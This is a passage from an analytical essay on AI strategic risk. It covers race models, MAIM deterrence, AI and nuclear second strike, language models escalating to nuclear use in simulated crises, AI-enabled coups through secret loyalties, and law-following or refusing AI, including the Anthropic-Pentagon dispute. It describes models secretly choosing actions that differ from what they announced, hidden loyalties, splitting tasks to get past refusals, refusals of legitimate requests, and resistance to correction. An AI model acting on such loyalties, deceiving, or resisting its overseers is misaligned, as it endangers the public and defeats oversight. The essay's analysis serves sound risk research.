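The risk rises with more teams and falls with less enmity. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.1, because it could lose if it were any more cautious.

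Extra teams can make the race slightly safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. At μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. This happens because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers knew almost nothing about where they stood in the race, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test results for their new AI models, so they know more about each other, and the paper's race model implies that this increases the danger. The paper's suggestions include merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring kinds of research in which cutting corners gains little.

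The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that the race has a single finish line, that all teams are equally hostile to each other, and that precautions always slow a team down. In practice, customers and armies want systems that work, which gives developers some reason to be careful even in a race.

### What counts as a disaster

The paper doesn't define "disaster", but the safety research it mentions aims at AI with values compatible with human ones. If the winner builds a tool, which by definition has no values of its own, the AI's values can't cause a disaster. One might then set *s* to 1 and conclude that the race is harmless.

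But a hurried team may skip the work needed to make its system a tool. Even a system that always obeys can be dangerous if its developer fails to protect it from theft or to test it before generals rely on it. The model fits such disasters less well because it assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team, while a rival that steals the system may benefit from the theft.

In the model, the winner's success also counts as a good outcome, whatever the winner does next. If a state builds a perfectly obedient AI and uses it to conquer its neighbours, the conquest doesn't count as a disaster. It appears only in the enmity term *e*, the loss that the other teams expect if a rival wins. Obedience may even raise *e*, because a government that fears its rival won't be reassured that the rival's AI follows orders. In the model, higher enmity leads every team to take fewer precautions. If AI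 is only a tool, then, one kind of disaster is ruled out, but the teams may have a stronger reason to race.

### For and against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing before they attack it. It has four assumptions:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever alone controls it will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to dominate the world.
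- A nation's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- Some rival is racing already or probably will.

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. Supporters of racing argue that faster progress would bring medical and economic benefits sooner, and that safety researchers need advanced systems to study. They also think a small lead could grow quickly once AI speeds up AI research.

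On this view, two rival states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express this with payoffs that only rank the outcomes, then revise two of them:

| Outcome | Payoffs according to supporters of racing | Revised payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 each | 3 each |
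| Only one state races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both states race | 2 each | 1 each |

They lower the payoff when both states race because a race makes catastrophe more likely and leaves less time to prevent it. They also lower the payoff for a state that races alone because its lead may not let it dominate. A system might give its owner decisive power over states far behind but not over one only slightly behind. Rivals could also sabotage the project or steal the leading model, since AI companies' security is generally thought too weak to stop a determined state.

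Under the revised payoffs, racing and not racing are equally good if the other state holds back, but racing is still better, by 1 to 0, if the other state races. Restraint therefore makes sense only if it affects what the rival does, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it does. Racing convinces rivals that they must race too, while a state that holds back can still try to deter them or reach an agreement. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

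The argument therefore depends heavily on how rivals respond. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no evidence in China's public rhetoric or investment that it was racing. Such evidence can go out of date quickly, and a government might not detect a secret project in time, but a government that treats every suspicion as proof will help start a race.

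The paper also lists five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which it defines as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Only one of them, a takeover by misaligned AGI, requires a system that pursues the wrong ends. Preventive war is another of the five. If a government believes that AGI will let its rival dominate the world, it has a reason to attack before the rival finishes building the AGI. The rival could promise not to use AGI for domination, but the promise would be hard to believe, and proof that the AI follows instructions wouldn't make it more credible.

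### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of attack as a deterrent. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would have to expect its rivals to disable the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being hit first.

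Hendrycks and colleagues' example of an escalation ladder starts with spying, followed by sabotage in which hackers or insiders secretly spoil the training of a new system. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities. They think states are already in this position, because spying and sabotage are relatively easy and nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

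Governments would still have to work to keep a standoff stable. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to make the steps of escalation clear, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They recommend building large data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a project is breaking the rules. They cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a precedent, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

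MAIM applies to AI that only follows instructions as well as to misaligned AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state's survival is in danger whether its rival keeps or loses control of a powerful AI. Nuclear weapons have no goals of their own, yet fear of them has led people to consider preventive attacks. The paper also notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

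Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that MAIM would last. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers train advanced systems without a huge data centre, so there would be no obvious target. Better security could also stop hackers and saboteurs, leaving missiles as the only credible threat. A government might then fire on a data centre that it wrongly believed was training a dangerous system. They still don't reject deterrence, because it could gain time for safety work and they can't say whether it would create more risk of nuclear escalation than the race it would replace.

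The hardest problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) seems to be deciding when to attack a rival's AI project. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but from outside, a data centre training a dangerous system may look much like one running a popular chatbot. Inspections would help, but governments would have to negotiate them, and one supposed advantage of MAIM is that it avoids lengthy treaty negotiations.

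### How AI could reward striking first

The danger changes once states use AI in their armed forces. Nuclear deterrence depends on *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that expects retaliation has little reason to attack. AI could weaken this expectation in several steps:

1. **Finding the weapons.** Governments hide some nuclear weapons on submarines and on launchers that move around. AI could search far more satellite images and sensor recordings than human analysts can. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide.
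2. **Hitting them in time.** A launcher's position is useful only until it moves, so the attacker has to keep track of it and aim quickly. Faster software shortens the gap between finding a target and hitting it.
3. **Cutting off the survivors.** Cyberattacks or swarms of autonomous drones could disable the command system, leaving some weapons intact but unable to receive an order.
4. **Stopping what is launched.** Missile defences that would fail against a full arsenal might cope with the few missiles left after a first strike.
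5. **Fear on both sides.** A state that doubts it could retaliate later has a reason to launch at the first warning, or to attack before it loses its weapons. Its rival can foresee this, and so has a reason to attack even sooner.

A hypothetical example shows how suddenly this could happen. Suppose a state has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one. On average five survive, and the chance of destroying all 50 is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. If the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher rises to 99%, the chance of destroying all 50 rises to about 61%. With a modest improvement in targeting, an attempt to disarm the victim goes from almost certain to fail to probably succeeding. The calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', which is unrealistic because a single flaw in the attacker's software could save many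 of them at once.

A 39% chance of losing a city would still deter almost any leader in peacetime, but it might not deter one convinced that the other side was about to strike.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI will shorten decision times, causing errors of judgement and making hotlines between leaders less useful. But they concede that AI might make military decisions more reliable. Faster analysis could give a leader extra minutes to think, but only if commanders don't use those minutes to act sooner.

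Throughout, the software can do exactly what its controllers ask. Each government may want better sensors only for defence, but its rival may still see them as preparation for a first strike. This is structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, and it resembles their example of the railway timetables of 1914. In a war that began this way, leaders would launch deliberately, so P2, the premise that a human chooses every harm, might be true. Deterrence would still have failed, because each leader had come to think that waiting was more dangerous than attacking.

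### Submarines, decoys and doubt

Defenders of deterrence reply, with good reason, that an attacker has to disable nearly all of the victim's nuclear weapons at once, while the victim needs only a few surviving weapons to retaliate. Submarines are hard to find because they can stay quiet and keep moving in a very large ocean. Governments can also build decoys, move their launchers more often, jam sensors and add backup communications.

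In the example above, decoys alone could protect most of the launchers. If the state adds 450 fake launchers that the attacker can't tell from the 50 real ones, an attacker with 100 accurate warheads can hit only a fifth of the 500 targets, and on average 40 real launchers survive. A state could also use AI to hide its retaliatory weapons, including through the elaborate AI-generated deceptions that Hendrycks and colleagues list among the threats to stability.

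An attacker would also have to trust a system that nobody had tried in a real nuclear war. Finding one submarine in a rehearsal is weak evidence that the system could find all of them at the same time. This uncertainty should make most leaders cautious, and it is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon make a first strike safe.

Countermeasures don't remove the danger, because deterrence also depends on what the potential victim believes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2018 study by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn to suggest that deterrence may be undermined if a state merely believes a rival can locate its weapons. A government can't easily confirm that its submarines are still hidden, and its rival has no reason to reassure it. Countermeasures also take money and time, so a state with a small arsenal could be vulnerable for years even if a superpower never was. P3 may therefore hold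 for the largest nuclear powers most of the time but fail during a bad crisis or for a weaker state.

### AI advice in real wars

Armies already use AI to help decide what to attack. The best-known American system, Project Maven, analyses images and video from drones to identify possible targets. US Central Command said in 2024 that it had used Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. That year, Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that software had suggested people and buildings to strike in Gaza. The Israeli army said its analysts check such targets independently.

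Targeting software can affect who dies without having aims of its own. The commander still sets the goal, but the software helps choose the means by selecting which targets people consider. Finding missile launchers is a related task to finding vehicles in drone footage, although a nuclear power will hide its launchers much more carefully.

Language models could bring AI into broader decisions. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, cite a Bloomberg report that the US Department of Defense tested five language models on military planning in a simulated conflict in 2023. The researchers think such models are more likely to advise humans than to have authority to act. A model that only advises can still strongly influence decisions if busy officers start to approve its suggestions with little thought.

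### Language models in simulated crises

No one has data on how language models would advise a president in a nuclear crisis, so researchers have had them run fictional countries in simulations. In each run of a study by Rivera and colleagues, one language model controlled eight nations that interacted over 14 simulated days. Each day, each nation could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The study tested five models and ran each one ten times in each of three scenarios, which started from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack.

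None of the five models showed a statistically significant move towards peace over the 14 days, and all tended to build up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2% of its actions in the peaceful scenario. GPT-4-Base, a raw model not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, used them in about 7%. It once explained a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept. The large gap between GPT-4-Base and the others is still useful evidence that training can affect escalation.

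In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

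At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and at least one side threatened a strategic attack, aimed at the enemy's homeland, in 76%. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. Threats rarely deterred opponents in these games, which seems to count against P3.

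Deadlines also made a large difference. Without a time limit, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models, usually after its opponents exploited its restraint. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. Testing it only in open-ended crises would have given the wrong idea of how it behaves.

The rules of Payne's game explain some of this aggression. The side that escalates further in a turn gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins outright. All-out nuclear war counts as mutual destruction only if both sides choose it in the same turn, so a side that launches it alone can win. Real leaders don't get territory as a reward for a nuclear attack, and they would have to live in the world afterwards. A player that learns these rules and never makes a concession may just be playing the game well.

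The game also includes random accidents, which replace a player's choice with a more extreme one. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme both times, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the paper's totals still count the accidents as the model's behaviour. Payne explains this in the text, but a reader who looks only at the totals will get the wrong impression. The accidents may be the most realistic part of the game, because the opponent sees the escalation but can't tell that it was unintended.

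News coverage often left out these details. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne saying that the models use battlefield nuclear weapons "routinely", which is true of his game, but the headline suggests a general preference for them. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls the study thoughtful and more carefully qualified than most headlines about it.

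The War on the Rocks article also reports its own war games, in which the models behaved differently. In the first two rounds, the players set their own agendas and found ways out of the crisis, even after one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third round, Red was told to resolve the long-standing dispute on its own terms, and the models started using nuclear weapons. The escalation expected from the earlier studies occurred only after Red received this instruction.

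That result is especially relevant to tool AI because the aggression in the third round came from an instruction. An obedient system could be dangerous because a government told it to win. A defender of P2 can fairly reply that a human chose that goal. But the human may have imagined a favourable settlement, and the model chose the means. A human adviser might have refused the order or asked whether the president really meant it.

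All of this is weak evidence about real leaders. Payne admits that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. No humans played his game, so it can't show whether people would have done better. But he cites an earlier comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

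The human record in nuclear crises is also harder to interpret than it looks. Fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a language model doesn't feel that fear. But, as Payne points out, we have only about 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons, and we can study only crises that ended without their use. The taboo against using them may be weaker than it seems. If so, the long peace between nuclear powers supports P3 less than P3's defenders suppose, with or without AI.

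### What the United States and China could agree on

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping took an early step in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That rules out the simplest danger, a machine that launches missiles by itself. It doesn't cover software that finds submarines, interprets warnings or recommends a response, any of which could lead a human leader to launch.

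Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think broader cooperation is possible because the United States and the Soviet Union managed it during the Cold War. Governments could agree on safety tests for advanced systems, share methods for preventing misuse, or jointly delay building AGI until they can do it more safely. They would need a way to check each other's compliance and a penalty, such as severe economic sanctions, that made cheating unattractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't estimate how likely governments are to agree to any of this, and they say concrete proposals for enforcement are scarce.

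Limits on building AI are probably easier to verify than limits on its use in war. Training the most advanced systems still takes large data centres, which inspectors can visit. Military software is much easier to hide, and a government can't prove that it has no program for tracking submarines without revealing a great deal about the programs it does have. An agreement could therefore slow the race to AGI but do almost nothing about the nuclear risks of military AI. It might be easier to check whether governments follow rules about behaviour, such as keeping hotlines open, giving notice of missile tests, and staying away from the other side's submarine patrol areas.

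## Obedience and the seizure of power

P3 also holds that large crimes need many willing helpers. A terrorist might use AI to do the work of helpers they could never find. A ruler already has an army, a police force and a civil service, but the people in them can stop the ruler by refusing to obey.

In August 1991 a group of Soviet hardliners tried to take power. They had tanks in Moscow and nominal command of the army, the police and the KGB. They wanted the KGB's Alpha commandos to storm the Russian parliament building, but the commandos balked, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

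Civilian workers and police can refuse orders too. A ruler who wants to cancel an election needs officials to announce it, engineers to shut down phone networks and police to arrest protesters. Each of them has to guess what the others will do. Anyone who expects to refuse alone has a strong reason to obey, but if they expect many others to refuse, they may worry that obeying will put them on the losing side. An early refusal can therefore lead to more if people hear about it.

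Suppose an unlawful order needs 20 officers to carry it out, and each has a 95% chance of complying. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. If obedient software replaces 15 of the officers, the chance rises to about 77%. If it replaces all 20, nobody is left to refuse. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that officers decide independently, when real officers influence one another.

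The example also leaves out the possibility that people who refuse can be replaced. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy refused too, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor. The two refusals still alerted the public, and Nixon was out of office within ten months. But many dictators have found all the helpers they needed. P3's defender relies on people refusing to obey, a restraint that often fails even without AI, so the question is how much of it AI would remove.

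Whether AI that only follows instructions could replace the people a ruler relies on depends on the job. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff by the end and roughly twice as many informants, in a country of about 16 million people. Much of their work was reading, listening and writing reports. A system that only answers questions could do a lot of it, by sorting intercepted messages and listing the people who seem disloyal. Replacing soldiers is much harder. It requires machines that can move, fight and hold a building, and software that can direct them without a human approving each step. A ruler could therefore automate surveillance long before automating the army.

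### Routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy. It describes three developments that would make this possible.

In the first, military or government leaders replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Human officers who have sworn an oath to a constitution may refuse an order to arrest the legislature. If systems designed to obey the president replaced those officers, the president would no longer have to persuade anyone to carry out the order.

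The second involves secret loyalties. The head of an AI project, or someone else with enough access, trains systems that appear to serve their users but actually serve that person. Military robots might pass the army's security tests and then carry out a coup once deployed. If companies use each generation of AI to build the next, a hidden loyalty could also spread to systems that person never worked on.

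The third is exclusive access, in which a few senior people in a company or government have the only systems with superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion or hacking, and use them to gain power until they can stage a coup. They may not need an army as large as the state's if they can keep other forces from intervening.

The first and third routes work with tool AI. The second is harder to classify. A robot with a secret loyalty is misaligned from the army's point of view, since it pursues ends the army didn't intend, but it perfectly obeys the person who planted the loyalty. Under P1, a system acts only on instruction, but the instructions could be anyone's. A buyer who is told that a system has no aims of its own still has to find out who else can give it orders.

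Davidson and colleagues think the resulting rule could last. Dictators usually depend on other people, so they can fall to a palace coup, a mutiny or a general strike. A ruler whose soldiers, police and workers are machines has much less to fear from these, and can use the same machines to find opponents before they organise. Permanent rule of this kind would be an existential catastrophe in the wider sense, even if nearly everyone survived.

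Such a regime might not be permanent, though. It could lose a war, and its ruler would eventually die. An AI system that only follows instructions would then need a new controller. The ruler could name an heir or leave standing orders, but an instruction-following agent would need a great deal of discretion to interpret those orders for decades. A regime that relied on simple AI tools might have a worse succession problem than an ordinary dictatorship, in which a party or a family can take over.

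A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a coup attempt would also make it much easier for misaligned systems to take over, because the plotter has to trust AI to seize power and can't easily use humans to check on it. If the AI were not following instructions, the plotter would find out very late.

### When a human supplies the strategy

In Bostrom's example, a very capable AI aims to make as many paperclips as possible. It plans, understands how power works, and realizes that it can make more paperclips by turning everything, including people, into them. If the system were instead brilliant at the technical work but made no strategic plans and had no idea what gaining power would involve, it would not take over anything by itself.

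A person could use an AI that only follows instructions to seize power. This person would write the step-by-step plan, guide the system through moments that call for judgement, hide its work from the authorities, and run more and more copies, while the system carried out the plan. The outcome could be as bad as in Bostrom's scenario for everyone except this person and perhaps a few collaborators. Carlsmith's three conditions for a dangerous system would all hold, but only for the person and the system together.

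Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, supports the idea that a program can do serious damage without agency or plans of its own. But people devised the sophisticated plan behind it, and carrying it out took a large team, years of work and detailed intelligence. The altered paperclip story requires a system that can do those people's work.

One objection is that this is the familiar problem of dual use, in which a technology with good uses also has bad ones. There are three replies:

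- A single AI system could be good at hacking, persuasion, research and planning, while a bomb only destroys.
- Copying a system costs almost nothing.
- Systems keep improving, so rules written for this year's may not suit next year's.

The first is the most relevant to coups, because seizing a country requires many kinds of work at once. The second helps less than it seems to, because a system that is easy to copy is also available to the ruler's opponents. The third is true of many technologies.

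Another objection is that a human and a machine that plan and pursue power together form an agent, so the usual arguments about agents already cover them. That seems right by definition, but human plotters with a machine call for different precautions than a misaligned machine does. Police, access controls and treaties can deal with the plotters, while misalignment is partly an engineering problem. Plotters also have to communicate with each other and with their systems, which leaves evidence that an investigator might find.

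A third difference makes the danger smaller, because a human can direct only so many systems at once. Somebody who approves every strategic decision might manage one cyberattack but could hardly run the police, the army and the ministries of a large country this way. To do that, they would have to let the systems plan for themselves. The altered example, in which the systems lack planning, therefore works best for the early stages of a takeover, while holding a whole country seems to require instruction-following agents.

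### Takeover by the machine or by its controller

This makes it harder to choose what kind of AI to build. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a dilemma about AGI, defined as AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. If AGI is misaligned, it may take power from humanity because power is useful for almost any goal. If it is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its designers or users want, those people may use it to take power from everyone else, since a system able to dominate humanity for its own ends could presumably also do so for theirs.

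They think the dilemma might be avoidable. If an AI serves one company's goals, everyone outside the company is exposed. But if it serves the goals of every being whose interests matter morally, nobody is left out, so the definition of alignment doesn't itself imply misuse. Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might be safe enough not to seize power and still be too unreliable to help anyone else do so. Or it might be dangerous in itself and still obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic order.

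Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish between static and dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system shares *A*'s goals now but may not follow if *A* changes its mind, while a dynamically aligned system keeps up with every change. They think dynamic alignment carries the higher risk of misuse, because a would-be dictator needs a system that stays obedient through a long plan with many changes of direction. This is particularly relevant to tools, since an ideal tool would stay obedient through all of those changes.

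They assume throughout that AGI pursues goals, and for readers who doubt this, they stipulate that it is a goal-directed autonomous agent. The first half of the dilemma depends heavily on this assumption. They accept that a system with a goal limited in time and space, such as having fun tonight, has less reason to seek extreme power than one told to maximise pleasure without limit. Most instructions to a tool are limited in this way. A system with no goals of its own can't take over for its own ends, though it might still gather power while carrying out a badly worded instruction.

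The second half doesn't need the assumption, because a human can supply the goal as long as the system is powerful and does what it is told. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that less agency makes misuse of AGI more likely. A superhuman agent with the goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed, while a system with no goals can't intentionally resist anything. If so, making AI more tool-like lowers the risk that it seizes power for itself but raises the risk that people misuse it.

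The exchange is only partial. A would-be dictator with a question-answering system still has to find people to act on its answers, and any of them may refuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also limit the claim to AGI. They expect less capable agents to remain easy to misuse, and to cause more harm when misused, because they can pursue a dangerous objective by themselves. For the next few years, then, an obedient agent may be more useful for a coup than an obedient question-answering system or an agent with firm principles.

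### Which alignment methods help a usurper

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung then ask which methods of aligning AI would raise the risk of misuse in practice. The answer depends partly on what the methods do and partly on who can apply them.

| Method or aim | How it works | Who can apply it | Likely effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | People, or another AI, rate a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kinds more common | Anyone who can train the model further | Training for helpfulness and honesty raises the risk, and training for harmlessness lowers it |
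| Representation engineering | Engineers insert patterns into the model's internal activity to make it more honest, helpful or obedient | Mostly its developers, plus anyone who steals or downloads the model | Raises it, by giving precise control over behaviour |
| Corrigibility | Designers aim for a system that accepts correction from outside | Its developers | Raises it, since whoever takes control can redirect the system |
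| Robustness | Training keeps behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile | Its developers | Has no direct way of raising it, and may block attempts to trick the model |

A small amount of inexpensive further training can undo a model's training for harmlessness. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a method of training a model on a second AI's ratings, acknowledges that the method also makes it easier to train harmful systems. Developers are the most direct danger, because they can retrain a model whenever they like and a government might force them to.

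The underlying argument is that an unaligned system would be too unpredictable for anybody to use in a complicated plot. That is plausible, but almost any work that makes a product function properly also helps people who misuse it, as reliable engines help bank robbers. The important question is how much more a particular method helps a usurper than it helps everyone else, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't estimate this. They examined only a few methods and call the matter "necessarily speculative". The table is best read as a list of side effects to check for, and it doesn't give a good reason to stop alignment research.

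### What might still stop a ruler

A defender of P3 can point out that rivals will have the same tools. If parliament, the courts, the press and opposition parties all have capable AI, none of them has to face a president's system unaided. This is a good reply to the route through exclusive access, and Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the most advanced systems among several parties and buying AI for critical uses from independent suppliers. It is a weaker reply to the route through loyal staff, because a judge with equally capable AI would still have no military force to use against a president who commands an automated army.

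Publishing powerful models for anyone to download would spread the tools most widely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are unsure about the net effect, because publication would make it harder for a few people to monopolise AI but would also give many more people a model whose safeguards they could remove. Publishing models might therefore help protect people from their own government while making it easier for a small group to attack everyone.

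An AI system that only writes plans, however capable it is, needs soldiers, police officers and power station engineers to cooperate, and in 2026 these are still overwhelmingly human in every large country. This is the best reason to think that a fully automated coup is not close. It is less reassuring about leaders who already hold office, because they need AI only to reduce their dependence on people who might object.

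Institutions are the last defence against a seizure of power. Courts can declare an order illegal, legislatures can refuse money, and voters can remove a government. These checks work only because officials carry out the court's ruling and stop obeying the minister. If software has replaced those officials, a ruling takes effect only if someone designed the software to follow it. The design of that software therefore helps determine the limits on the government's power, whether or not anyone has debated it.

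### Systems that refuse

The obvious remedy is to build the refusal into the machine. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that designers make AI agents refuse orders that would break a core set of laws, including constitutional provisions and basic criminal law. It warns of "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their employers and willing to break the law for them. The proposal gives agents duties without requiring that they have legal rights. These duties are somewhat like those of an employee, who can't excuse a crime by saying that the boss ordered it.

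Anthropic's published constitution for Claude (2026) has a similar aim but relies less on law. It asks Claude to refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. Its stated reason is that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to cooperate.

AI systems that can refuse orders will sometimes refuse legitimate ones. Suppose an army's systems receive a million orders, one of which is part of a coup. The systems refuse coup orders 99% of the time and mistakenly refuse one legitimate order in a thousand. They will almost certainly refuse the coup order, but also about a thousand legitimate ones, some perhaps in the middle of a battle. Designers can reduce that number by limiting refusal to obvious cases, but then a careful plotter will divide the coup into steps that each look innocent. The hackers who told Claude they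 were testing a company's defences used a simple form of this trick.

Legality doesn't settle every case either. A leader who controls the legislature can change the law first, and many seizures of power have begun with an emergency decree that looked valid at the time. The system would have to judge whether such a decree was lawful, perhaps before any court had considered it. Deferring to the government's lawyers would offer little protection, but if the system decides for itself, it may overrule elected officials even though voters never chose its designers.

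The most serious drawback is that a system that resists a dictator's attempt to retrain it might also resist an engineer who is fixing a genuine fault, and the system itself would decide which was which. To avoid this, Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to decline to take part, like a conscientious objector, but not to lie, commit sabotage or escape to prevent people from correcting it. That seems sensible while nobody can verify a model's values, but it also means that a ruler who controls the training can eventually get an obedient model. Like the resignations of 1973, this kind of refusal could cause delay and alert other people, who would then have to act.

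A system that refuses some orders is not quite a tool. It still does nothing without an instruction, so P1 holds if read literally, but the user now shares control with the designer, whose instructions take priority. Many arguments about whether AI should obey are therefore really about which humans it should obey.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

This question reached the courts in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department (which the administration calls the Department of War) had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic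 dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. In February a department spokesman quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who should make the final decision. A system that only followed the law would have met the department's demand, at least on paper, but Anthropic wanted limits that the law might not impose.

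Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. He threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk or to use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the department designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

The courts have ruled differently on the two designations. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The court added that the department was free to choose a different supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under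 FASCSA* explains that the law behind the first designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law behind the second covers "any person" and, in the majority's view, requires no hostile intent.

The appeals court found it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. One judge had worried at a hearing in May that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

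That concern is legitimate, but the evidence for it was weak. The refused questions came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The disputed limits, by contrast, existed only in a contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department was using Claude. A soldier can refuse an unlawful order when it is given, but a supplier in Anthropic's position has to refuse months in advance, in a contract, and may never learn whether the customer complied.

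Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made the democratic objection in a post quoted by MeriTalk, saying that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". He has a point, since nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and a company that could veto military operations would have a worrying amount of power of its own. But Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. Withdrawing labour is different from taking command, and it is the kind of refusal P3 relies on.

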